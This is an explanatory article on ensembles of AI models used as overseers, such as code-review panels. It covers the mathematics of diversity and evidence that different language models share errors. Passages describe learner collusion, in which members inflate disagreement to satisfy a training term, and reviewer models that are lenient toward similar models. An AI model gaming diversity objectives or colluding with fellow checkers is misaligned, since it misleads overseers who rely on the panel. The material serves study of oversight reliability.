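# Enforced Diversity in Model Ensembles: Informative and Manufactured Disagreement

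## What an overseer hopes to learn when models disagree

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, called members, that answer the same question, with some rule combining their answers into one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice for neural networks to 1990, when Hansen and Salamon proposed training several networks on different parts of the data. Ensembles are usually used because the combined answer tends to be more accurate than a typical member's.

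More recently, people have begun to use groups of AI models for oversight. The groups check the work of other AI models, and disagreement within a group is treated as a sign that a human should look more closely. Some builders enforce diversity by training or instructing the members to differ. It is much less clear how much an overseer can learn from disagreement produced this way.

Code review is a good example because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. To keep a reviewer model from silently approving a bad change, *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes running several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, and requiring consensus before sign-off. Suppose three models each read a proposed code change and estimate the probability that it is unsafe to merge. Their estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the human in charge has time to read only a few changes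 a day.

### Models, losses and pooled answers

A model here is a function that takes an input (the code change) and returns a prediction (the probability). A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. With squared loss, and with "unsafe" written as 1, the member that reported 0.9 on an unsafe change has a loss of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while the member that reported 0.1 has a loss of 0.81. The 0/1 loss, a cruder measure, is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss on examples with known answers.

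Pooling combines several predictions into one. Plain averaging gives 0.4 here, below the cutoff of 0.5, so the change passes. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result, which gives about 0.39. Majority voting turns each report into a verdict and counts the verdicts. Two are "safe" and one is "unsafe", so the change passes again.

A stricter rule, under which every member must approve, would stop the change in the example and have a person read it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026) used this rule in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, where committees of up to six open models judged whether AI-written database queries were correct. They reasoned that a false accept can silently corrupt later work, whereas a false reject only sends the query to a human. An overseer who sees only an averaged or majority answer may never learn that one member objected.

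### What a disagreement is good for

Disagreement can improve the pooled answer even if nobody examines it, because errors cancel. If each of the three reviewers misjudges 10% of changes, and their errors are independent, a majority vote fails on only 2.8% of changes, those that at least two reviewers misjudge. If all three misjudge the same changes, the vote fails on 10%, and the two extra reviewers don't improve accuracy. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) defines an ensemble's diversity as the average loss of its members minus the loss of the pooled prediction. For the reports 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 under squared loss, the diversity is about 0.13.

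An overseer usually wants to know which particular answers may be wrong, so it matters which answers the members disagree on. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model write an answer and measured how improbable its words were according to a second model. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. In one pairing, the first model's uncertainty scored 0.50 and the measure from the second model scored 0.90.

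The advantage did not hold everywhere. On a set of trivia questions, one model's surprise at its own answer scored 0.885, while a second model's surprise at that answer scored only 0.772. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures are better evidence for the principle than for how a current code reviewer would perform. Still, their disagreement carried information about error even though nobody had trained them to disagree.

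The last use of disagreement is to choose between rules rather than single answers, since training data often fit more than one rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One model could sort the pictures by animal and another by background, and both would be perfect on the training data. They would disagree about a cow in the desert, and one correct label for that picture would show which rule to keep. Chest X-rays give a more worrying example. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that treats it, so a model can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

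Suppose three reviewers are trained on an archive of past code changes. Every safe change in it added tests and left the code that checks user input intact, while every unsafe change did neither. Two reviewers learn to treat changes with tests as safe, and the third learns to trace user input through the program. All three do equally well on the archive. When a new change includes tests but removes an input check, they rate the risk at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The dissent reveals a rival rule and shows the overseer that the other two reviewers rely on a spurious one, which fits the training data but fails when conditions change.

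An ensemble can serve one of these uses and fail another. In the case just described, averaging and majority voting both give the wrong answer because two of the three members share the spurious rule, but the disagreement is still very useful. Lee and colleagues therefore use a small number of labels to pick one member and discard the rest.

The opposite also happens. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles of neural networks raise accuracy, but that their diversity does not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. A single larger network gave the same benefits. So a team could see an ensemble improve accuracy and wrongly infer that its disagreements are good warning signs.

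Disagreement, however it is used, also cannot reveal errors that all the models share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable error of a typical member into a visible part, which pooling removes, and an invisible part, which remains in the pooled prediction and includes these shared errors. If all three reviewers had learned the rule about tests, the dangerous change would have passed without objection.

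### Informative and manufactured disagreement

Suppose the same change gets the same three reports, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, but the third reviewer relies on the presence of tests, as the other two do. Its training also rewarded it whenever its answer differed from theirs. It reports 0.9 because the others report low numbers, and it would have done the same for a harmless change.

Disagreement is *informative* if it helps to predict error, or if it comes from a rival rule that the evidence also supports. It is *manufactured* if the training objective or the instruction produces it whether or not there is an error or such a rule. These terms are descriptive, not standard. The closest term in the technical literature is the "pseudo-diversity" of Jeffares and colleagues, and Wood and colleagues similarly warn against ensemble members that differ "just for the sake of it".

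Psychologists studied this problem earlier in human groups. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The role-play had three versions, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. This suggests that the words of an objection are only part of what makes it useful, though a study of people proves nothing about training objectives for models.

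The three reports are identical in both histories, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. The diversity is 0.13 in both, and under squared loss it would still be 0.13 if the change were safe and the dissenter wrong. The difference appears only over many changes. If a reviewer objects to 60% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, each objection multiplies the odds of a real problem by twelve. If it objects to 30% of each, an objection doesn't change the odds.

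Enforced diversity can produce informative disagreement as well as manufactured disagreement, and one ensemble may well produce both on different inputs. A reward for dissent might lead the third reviewer to discover the cue about user input, which it would otherwise have ignored. It is reasonable to hope for this, because members trained without pressure to differ tend to settle on the same simple rule. Three methods of enforcing diversity are in use, and each can fail in a different way.

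The most direct way to enforce diversity is to add a term to the training loss that rewards members for giving different outputs. Jeffares and colleagues found that members can satisfy such a term through learner collusion, shifting their outputs in opposite directions so that diversity rises but the pooled prediction stays the same. For example, three reviewers that would each have reported 0.4 can instead report 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average is still 0.4, but an overseer now sees a sharp disagreement created by the training loss.

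Another approach trains the members to give correct answers on the training data and to disagree on unlabelled data, where no correct answers are provided. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as agreeing on what is known and interpreting the unknown differently. If the first model recognises objects by texture, a second model that must contradict it on new images may learn to use shape. But contradiction does not guarantee that the second model uses a new cue. Lee and colleagues point out that a model could give the opposite answer to another on every unlabelled input and still rely on the same features. Their method therefore trains models to make predictions that are close to statistically independent, which is a weaker requirement than opposite answers.

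The easiest way to change how much language models disagree is an instruction in the prompt. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions and varied the tone that the prompt asked for. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the mix of models. When they were told to stress-test the other side, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%. The instruction affected their answers far less, and in over 90% of comparisons they ended with the answer option they had started with.

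Prompt wording can also shift a reviewer's probability estimates when the evidence is unchanged. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four language-model code reviewers, changing only the stated cost of approving a bad patch and the approval threshold that follows from it. The patch and the evidence stayed the same, so the reported probability of failure should have too, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of that was noise, since the reviewers' numbers also varied when the prompt did not change. The movement beyond the noise was 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four reviewers it was too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, three copies of one reviewer with different policies in their prompts would disagree somewhat more than three identical copies, though none had found anything new in the code.

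### Two ways to be misled

Disagreement between models is useful to an overseer mainly because there is too much code to check every answer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. At Anthropic, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced a team of reviewing agents, though humans still approve the changes (Anthropic, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). More automation may not relieve the shortage of attention. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

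The overseer reads the changes the ensemble flags and lets the rest through. A false alarm wastes limited reading time on a change that is fine, and after enough false alarms people learn to ignore the tool. When the ensemble fails to flag a bad change, the error is harder to notice because the overseer never reads that change.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the second danger under the name of false agreement, which occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on how often each checker errs, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

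false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one reviewer passes 10% of unsafe changes and another passes 5%. If their errors are independent, both pass the same unsafe change 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. In the worst case it is 5%, and the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the better one missed. Lower correlation helps only if the reviewers stay accurate, so a reviewer whose errors are less correlated but more frequent may not make the overseer any safer.

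Larger panels do not remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was unanimously wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous vote by ten such judges provides about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

People may also respond more to agreement than to disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of input. Participants followed the advice more when they were shown that the parts of the system agreed. Showing them disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it held information about which advice was wrong. This may be partly because the interface never explained what a disagreement meant.

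Manufactured disagreement can both waste an overseer's time and make them trust the panel too much. A reviewer whose training rewarded dissent objects to harmless changes, and somebody has to read those objections. The frequent objections also make the three reviewers look independent, so their unanimous approvals seem to carry more weight. If all three still judge a change by whether it includes tests, those approvals deserve no more trust than one reviewer's would.

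## How diversity enters the error of an ensemble

The diversity of an ensemble is a difference between two losses, but with squared loss and plain averaging, it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this difference equals the spread of the members' predictions around their average. They called this spread the ambiguity, written as DIV in the formulas below.

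### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose M members predict f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_M. Their average is f̄ and the correct answer is t. A survey by Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), *Diversity Creation Methods*, gives a short proof. It starts by splitting each member's error into the distance from the member to the average and the distance from the average to the answer:

f_i − t = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − t)

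Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − t)² = (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − t)

The next step is to average this over all the members. The last term then disappears, because the members' deviations from their own average sum to zero and the factor (f̄ − t) is the same for every member. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(f̄ − t)² = average of (f_i − t)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

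pooled loss = average member loss − DIV

An ensemble can perform better than another even if its members are much worse. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two members both predict 11. Each has a loss of 1, the pooled prediction is 11 with a loss of 1, and DIV is 0. If two other members predict 12 and 8, each has a loss of 4, but their pooled prediction is 10, so the pooled loss is 0 and DIV is 4.

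This ranking depends on the correct answer. If the answer is 12 and the predictions stay the same, the first pair still has a pooled loss of 1. The second pair now has losses of 0 and 16, which average 8. Its DIV is still 4, so its pooled loss is 4, and the more diverse pair is now the worse one.

DIV is never negative, so the pooled prediction's error is never larger than the members' average error. The pooled prediction can still be worse than the best member. When the answer was 12, one member of the second pair had it exactly right, and averaging moved the prediction away from 12. Brown and colleagues explain that pooling is better on average than picking a member at random, which is useful when nobody knows which member is best.

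Krogh and Vedelsby concluded from their result: "We want the networks to disagree!" This holds only if the members' own errors do not increase. They also used disagreement as a warning sign, since the pooled loss cannot be below zero and the average member loss must therefore be at least as large as DIV. The three code reviewers had a DIV of about 0.13, so their average squared loss must be at least about 0.13 whether the change is safe or not.

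For an overseer, this bound has two limits. It applies only to the members, so the pooled answer can be perfect even when DIV is large, as with the predictions 12 and 8. A small DIV also doesn't show that the members are accurate, since two members that both predict 11 have a DIV of 0 and are both wrong.

Even so, Krogh and Vedelsby found disagreement useful for choosing training examples in their own experiment. They trained five networks to approximate a square wave from a handful of examples, using a loss that did not reward disagreement. To choose each new example, they drew 800 random inputs and took the one on which the networks disagreed most. This ensemble had significantly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

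### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of predictions, but someone deciding how to train an ensemble needs to know its expected error over the training sets and random starting weights it might get. *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (Ueda and Nakano, 1996) gives a formula for that expected error.

Imagine training the whole ensemble many times, with fresh data and fresh starting weights each time. A member's prediction for a given input will vary from run to run. Its bias is the distance between its average prediction over all the runs and the correct answer. Its variance measures how widely its predictions scatter around that average. The covariance of two members measures how far they scatter together, and it is positive if they tend to be too high in the same runs and too low in the same runs. With each quantity averaged over the members,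 or over pairs of members for the covariance, the formula is

expected pooled loss = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Noise in the correct answers would add a constant that no ensemble can remove.

In an ensemble of five members with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3, the variance contributes 4/5 = 0.8 to the expected loss and the covariance contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, for a total of 3.2 plus the squared bias. If the covariance is 0, the expected loss falls to 0.8 plus the squared bias. Adding members helps much less than lowering the covariance. With a covariance of 3, even a thousand members would have an expected loss of about 3.0 plus the squared bias.

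Covariance can also be negative, in which case the members' errors tend to cancel. The variance of the pooled prediction cannot fall below zero, which limits how negative the average covariance can be. For five members with a variance of 4, it cannot be lower than −1. At that point the variance and covariance terms cancel exactly, leaving only the squared bias.

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) point out in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* that Markowitz published an equivalent decomposition in 1952, in work that became the basis of portfolio theory. An investor who holds many shares that rise and fall together is not much safer than one who holds a single share.

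It is tempting to conclude that a builder should push the covariance down and leave the bias and variance alone. The trouble is that training changes predictions, and all three terms depend on the same predictions. Brown and colleagues made the connection explicit by taking the expected value of each part of the ambiguity decomposition. In the simple case where all members have the same average prediction over many runs, the result is

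expected average member loss = bias² + variance

expected DIV = variance − [variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance]

The variance appears in both lines, so a change that makes the members scatter more widely can increase both diversity and member loss, and the increases may cancel when diversity is subtracted from member loss. If the members have different average predictions, the shared term also includes the spread between those averages, which makes it larger.

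The cancellation can be complete. For example, assume that the five members above, with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3, have no bias, and that each member's prediction gets a random offset, with the five offsets summing to zero in every run. The pooled prediction does not change. If each offset has a variance of 12, the members' variance rises from 4 to 16 and their covariance falls from 3 to 0.

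| Five members, no bias | Variance | Covariance | Average member loss | DIV | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated members | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Uncorrelated members, same variance | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Correlated members plus offsets | 16 | 0 | 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 |

The offsets raised diversity sixteenfold but did not improve the pooled loss. Someone who checked only the covariance would think the second and third ensembles were equally good, and someone who checked only the diversity would prefer the third. The second row is possible to reach, since members that learn from different data may well have less correlated errors at the same variance. But pressure to reduce covariance can just as easily lead to the third row, which makes learner collusion possible.

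### Cross-entropy and other losses

Models that output probabilities usually train on cross-entropy, not squared loss. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer, so confident errors produce a large loss. If a change is unsafe, a reviewer that reported a risk of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that reported 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

Wood and colleagues extended the ambiguity decomposition to cross-entropy and a broad family of other losses. Their main requirement is that the pooling rule match the loss. The matching rule picks the prediction that would give the members the smallest average loss if it were the correct answer. This is the plain average for squared loss and geometric pooling for cross-entropy.

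DIV then has a simple meaning for all these losses. It is the average loss that the members would have if the pooled prediction were the truth. (For cross-entropy, the calculation leaves out the part of the loss that remains even for a perfect prediction of an uncertain outcome. The remainder is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

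We can check this with the three code reviewers, whose geometrically pooled estimate was about 0.39. If the change is unsafe, the average member loss is 1.34 and the pooled loss is 0.95. If it is safe, the losses are 0.88 and 0.49. The diversity, which is the difference between the two losses, is 0.39 in both cases. It matches the pooled probability only by coincidence.

Plain averaging, a popular method, breaks this pattern. It gives a pooled probability of 0.4, and the gain over the average member is then 0.42 if the change is unsafe and 0.37 if it is safe. The pooled loss is still never higher than the average member loss, but the size of the gain depends on the true outcome as well as the predictions. A team that averages probabilities and reports a "diversity" under cross-entropy should therefore explain how it calculated the number.

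Wood and colleagues left open which losses allow a clean split of this kind. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, considered continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction is exactly right. He proved that the only ones that split cleanly into bias and variance are Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after a change of variables.

A Bregman divergence is the gap between a bowl-shaped curve and its tangent at the prediction, measured at the correct answer. If the curve is q², the gap is the squared error. A different curve gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Absolute error and the 0/1 loss are not Bregman divergences, which explains why earlier researchers could not find a clean split for them.

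For losses inside the family, Wood and colleagues proved a decomposition into three parts, again leaving aside the noise in the answers:

expected pooled loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

"Bias" here is measured as a loss, so under squared loss it is already squared. It is the average of the members' biases, whereas Ueda and Nakano's formula uses the bias of the whole ensemble. For members of the same type, such as networks that share a design and differ only in their data and starting weights, diversity cannot exceed the average variance. Pooling such members can therefore at best cancel the variance, leaving the bias unchanged.

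In a test by Wood and colleagues on California house prices, thirty decision trees had a pooled loss of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was average bias. Models of different types can have different biases, in which case pooling them can reduce the bias. This is a reason to build a review panel from different kinds of model, if they are comparably accurate.

Diversity is subtracted in the formula for expected loss, but Wood and colleagues point out that increasing it lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. They compared ensembles of small neural networks (20 hidden units each) with ensembles of larger ones (100 each) on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks was more accurate because its members had lower bias and variance.

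Another of their comparisons shows that diversity is a better guide to an ensemble's improvement when the quality of the individual members stays the same. As they added trees to ensembles on the digit images, diversity tracked the improvement in classification error almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Adding members of the same type leaves the average bias and variance unchanged, so only diversity can account for the improvement. When they kept the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, r² dropped to about 0.59, because depth also changes how good the individual trees are.

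Wood and colleagues conclude that builders should manage diversity as one of three quantities that trade off, rather than try to maximise it. This conclusion follows from the decomposition, in which changing one term can also change the others, and doesn't depend on their experiments, which are small and meant as illustrations.

### "Good" and "bad" diversity in majority votes

Many panels vote, and the natural measure for a vote is the 0/1 loss. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived a decomposition for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of voters:

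majority error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the share of all votes cast that go against the majority on questions where the majority is right, and bad diversity is the share of all votes cast that go against it on questions where it is wrong.

Suppose three voters answer two questions. On the first, two are right and one is wrong. The average member error is 1/3 and the majority error is 0, so the dissenting vote counts as good diversity of 1/3. On the second, one is right and two are wrong. The average member error is 2/3 and the majority error is 1, so the dissenting vote counts as bad diversity of 1/3. Over both questions, the average member error is 1/2 and good and bad diversity are 1/6 each, so the majority error is 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, the same as the average member error.

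Each question produced a two-to-one split, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which split was the good one. Wood and colleagues proved that, under the 0/1 loss, the gain from combining votes depends on the correct answer no matter how the votes are combined. The gain can be negative, so a majority vote can do worse than its average member. Under squared loss, averaging the predictions never does worse than the average member.

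The arrangement of voters' errors across questions can greatly change the error of their majority vote. Brown and Kuncheva consider three voters who are each right 60% of the time. Over ten questions, they cast 18 correct votes and 12 wrong ones. In the best arrangement, exactly two voters are right on each of nine questions and all three are wrong on the tenth, which gives a majority error of 10%. In the worst, exactly one voter is right on each of six questions and all three are right on the other four, which gives a majority error of 60%. The worst arrangement wastes correct votes on questions where they are outvoted or where two would have been enough.

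In the accurate panel, the majority is right on every split, and the only error is unanimous. In the inaccurate panel, the majority is wrong on every split. An overseer who reviewed only the splits would therefore miss the accurate panel's error but catch all of the inaccurate panel's errors. "Good" and "bad" here describe how disagreement affects the vote, not how useful it is as a warning.

Brown and Kuncheva also simulated ensembles of different sizes, drawn from a pool of 2,000 simple classifiers that were only slightly better than chance. Some ensembles of three had much more good diversity than bad, and others had the reverse. The balance was steadier with 31 members and hardly varied with 1,001. Review panels built from language models often have only a few members, so their balance may depend a good deal on luck, although it would probably vary less with better members. Brown and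 Kuncheva did not recommend a way to use the decomposition in training.

### Ten measures that predicted little

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten of the many diversity measures that researchers had proposed by then. One counts the questions on which exactly one member of a pair is right. Another, the double-fault measure, counts those on which both are wrong. An entropy measure is highest when right and wrong votes are split as evenly as possible. All ten use a record of which members were right on each question, which is more than an overseer knows when a new answer comes in.

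Kuncheva and Whitaker gave an example of how such a measure can fail. In an ensemble of three, two members are always right and the third is always wrong. The entropy measure is at its maximum of 1, and the majority vote is always right. If a copy of the bad member replaces one of the good ones, the entropy measure is still 1, but the majority vote is always wrong.

They then ran four experiments. The first used simulated teams whose members all had about the same accuracy and whose pairs were all about equally dependent. On these teams, the measures' rank correlations with the gain from voting were above 0.93 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that a measure ordered the teams perfectly by gain.

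The second experiment relaxed the condition on pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible teams of three voters who were each right on exactly 18 of 30 questions. The correlation fell to about 0.5 for nine of the ten measures and was 0.74 for the other. One team's errors were negatively correlated, which ought to be ideal, but its majority vote was right on only 17 questions, one fewer than each member alone. Each measure still had a threshold above which voting always beat the individual members.

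The relationship between diversity and ensemble performance was weaker on real data. The third experiment used 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, with each member given a different subset of ten measurements. The absolute correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's gain over the best member were between 0.17 and 0.38. For two measures, including double-fault, teams that counted as less diverse tended to gain slightly more. The fourth experiment used teams of nine on two other datasets, and the average correlations between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. A few individual correlations were much higher, but they depended on the measure and on how the team was built.

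Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that diversity is a sensible aim but that it was unclear whether the measures had any practical value. They noted that voting made little difference on the tumour data, so there was not much for the measures to predict, and they thought that methods designed to create complementary members might show a stronger relationship.

The later theory helps explain their results. The measures did well when the members' accuracy and the dependence between pairs were nearly constant, and badly when these could vary. Similarly, diversity stopped tracking the gain when Wood and colleagues changed the depth of their trees. Accuracy and dependence are rarely so stable when builders enforce diversity, because pushing members to differ can also change their accuracy.

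### Why the cause of disagreement matters

The proof of the ambiguity decomposition uses one fact about the members, that their deviations from their average sum to zero. This is true of any set of numbers, so the decomposition holds whether the members differ because they found different evidence, started from different random weights, or received a reward for being different. The decompositions for other losses and for majority votes also hold regardless of the cause.

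In the earlier example, two members both predict 11 when the answer is 10. If a reward for difference moves them to 13 and 9, DIV rises from 0 to 4, the average member loss rises from 1 to 5, and the pooled loss stays at 1. If each member instead learns from a different part of the evidence and they predict 12 and 8, DIV is again 4, but the pooled loss is 0.

Pooling cut the loss from 5 to 1 in the first case, but reporting that reduction alone would be misleading because the members had a loss of only 1 before the reward made them diverge. DIV compares an ensemble with its current members. Judging whether enforcing diversity helped requires knowing how the members would have performed, and how much they would have disagreed, without the pressure to differ.

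## How much models disagree when nobody makes them

Models in an ensemble can disagree without being rewarded or instructed to. Two neural networks with the same design and training data will give somewhat different predictions if they start from different random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The order of the training examples adds some variation too, because each adjustment depends on the ones before it. Models can differ further if they learn from different data, have different architectures, or come from different developers, who each have their own way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

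Some of these sources add little disagreement once another is present. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that predict text one character at a time. Pairs that differed in both starting weights and data order disagreed only about 4% more, on average, than pairs that differed in starting weights alone.

### The error that disagreement reveals

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal model would have some loss. The loss above that floor is avoidable error, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split it in two:

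avoidable error of an average member = DIV + avoidable error of the pooled prediction

DIV is the visible part of the avoidable error. Suppose the average member has a loss of 3.0, the pooled prediction has a loss of 2.8, and the floor is 2.0. The avoidable error is then 1.0, and DIV is 0.2. With geometric pooling, an overseer can calculate DIV from the predictions alone, but not the remaining 0.8, which includes the errors that all members share.

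Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured DIV in 72 comparisons between public models and in 35 versions of their own small models. DIV shrank slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20 across model families, so making the members ten times larger reduces their disagreement by about 17% to 37%.

Invisible error shrank faster than DIV. For pairs of Alibaba's open Qwen models, the exponents were about 0.12 for DIV and 0.28 for invisible error, so a tenfold increase in size would cut DIV by about 24% and invisible error by about 47%. Larger models disagree less, but their disagreement covers a growing share of the error that remains. The size of that share depends on the floor, which has to be estimated.

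Unforced disagreement was also a fairly good guide to where error was high. Among the larger public models, it ranked pieces of text by their estimated avoidable error better than a single model's uncertainty did. The models disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games and music notation, where one would expect more avoidable error. An ensemble with enforced diversity has to improve on this unforced baseline.

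### Members that share their early training

Training several models from scratch is expensive, so builders often train one model part of the way and then continue it in several versions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with copies that started from the same partly trained model and saw the remaining data in different orders. They compared the copies' disagreement with that of fully independent models and fitted this formula:

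share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. The formula predicts a loss of 82% if the copies separate with a tenth of training left, but this is outside the range the experiment covered. The formula must become inaccurate at some point, because copies that share all their training are identical, yet it would still leave them 14% of their disagreement.

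Many review panels consist of one base model fine-tuned several times. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the same experiments, pairs of LoRA models disagreed two to four times less than pairs that branched from the same point and had all their weights updated.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found something similar for language models acting as judges. Two fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A panel of such versions is probably the least independent a team could build, apart from asking the same model repeatedly.

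### Shared mistakes across developers

The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps, using the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, each covering more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

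Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models. Sharing a company added nearly 7 percentage points to the agreement rate on the first leaderboard and about 2 on the second, where a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. One surprising pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

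Models that reason differently could still produce these figures. Some questions may have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, and accurate models may fail mostly on those questions. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the count of shared errors, because two models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that allows for some of this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate:

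CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. When the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses those instead of only the top answers.

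Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. They also found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A model reviewing code could therefore be too lenient towards code from a similar model, even one built by another company.

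This trend and the growing visible share that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found concern different things, although they seem to conflict. One is about a model's average loss over all the text it predicts, and the other is about which wrong answer it gives on a test. Review panels give verdicts, so the evidence about answers is probably the better guide to how they will behave.

Studies of newer models have mostly had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Strong judges from different companies shared errors about as much (0.42) as strong judges from the same company (0.40). Adjusting for how hard each item was for weaker models made almost no difference. The errors of a strong judge and a weak one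 had an average correlation of only 0.07.

The pattern extends to other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

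Some models are less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from the target. Eight of the models had an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the rest. Those two also had the best scores, so their correlations may be low because they had little error to share. Still, a builder who measures candidate models may find a pair that complement each other well.

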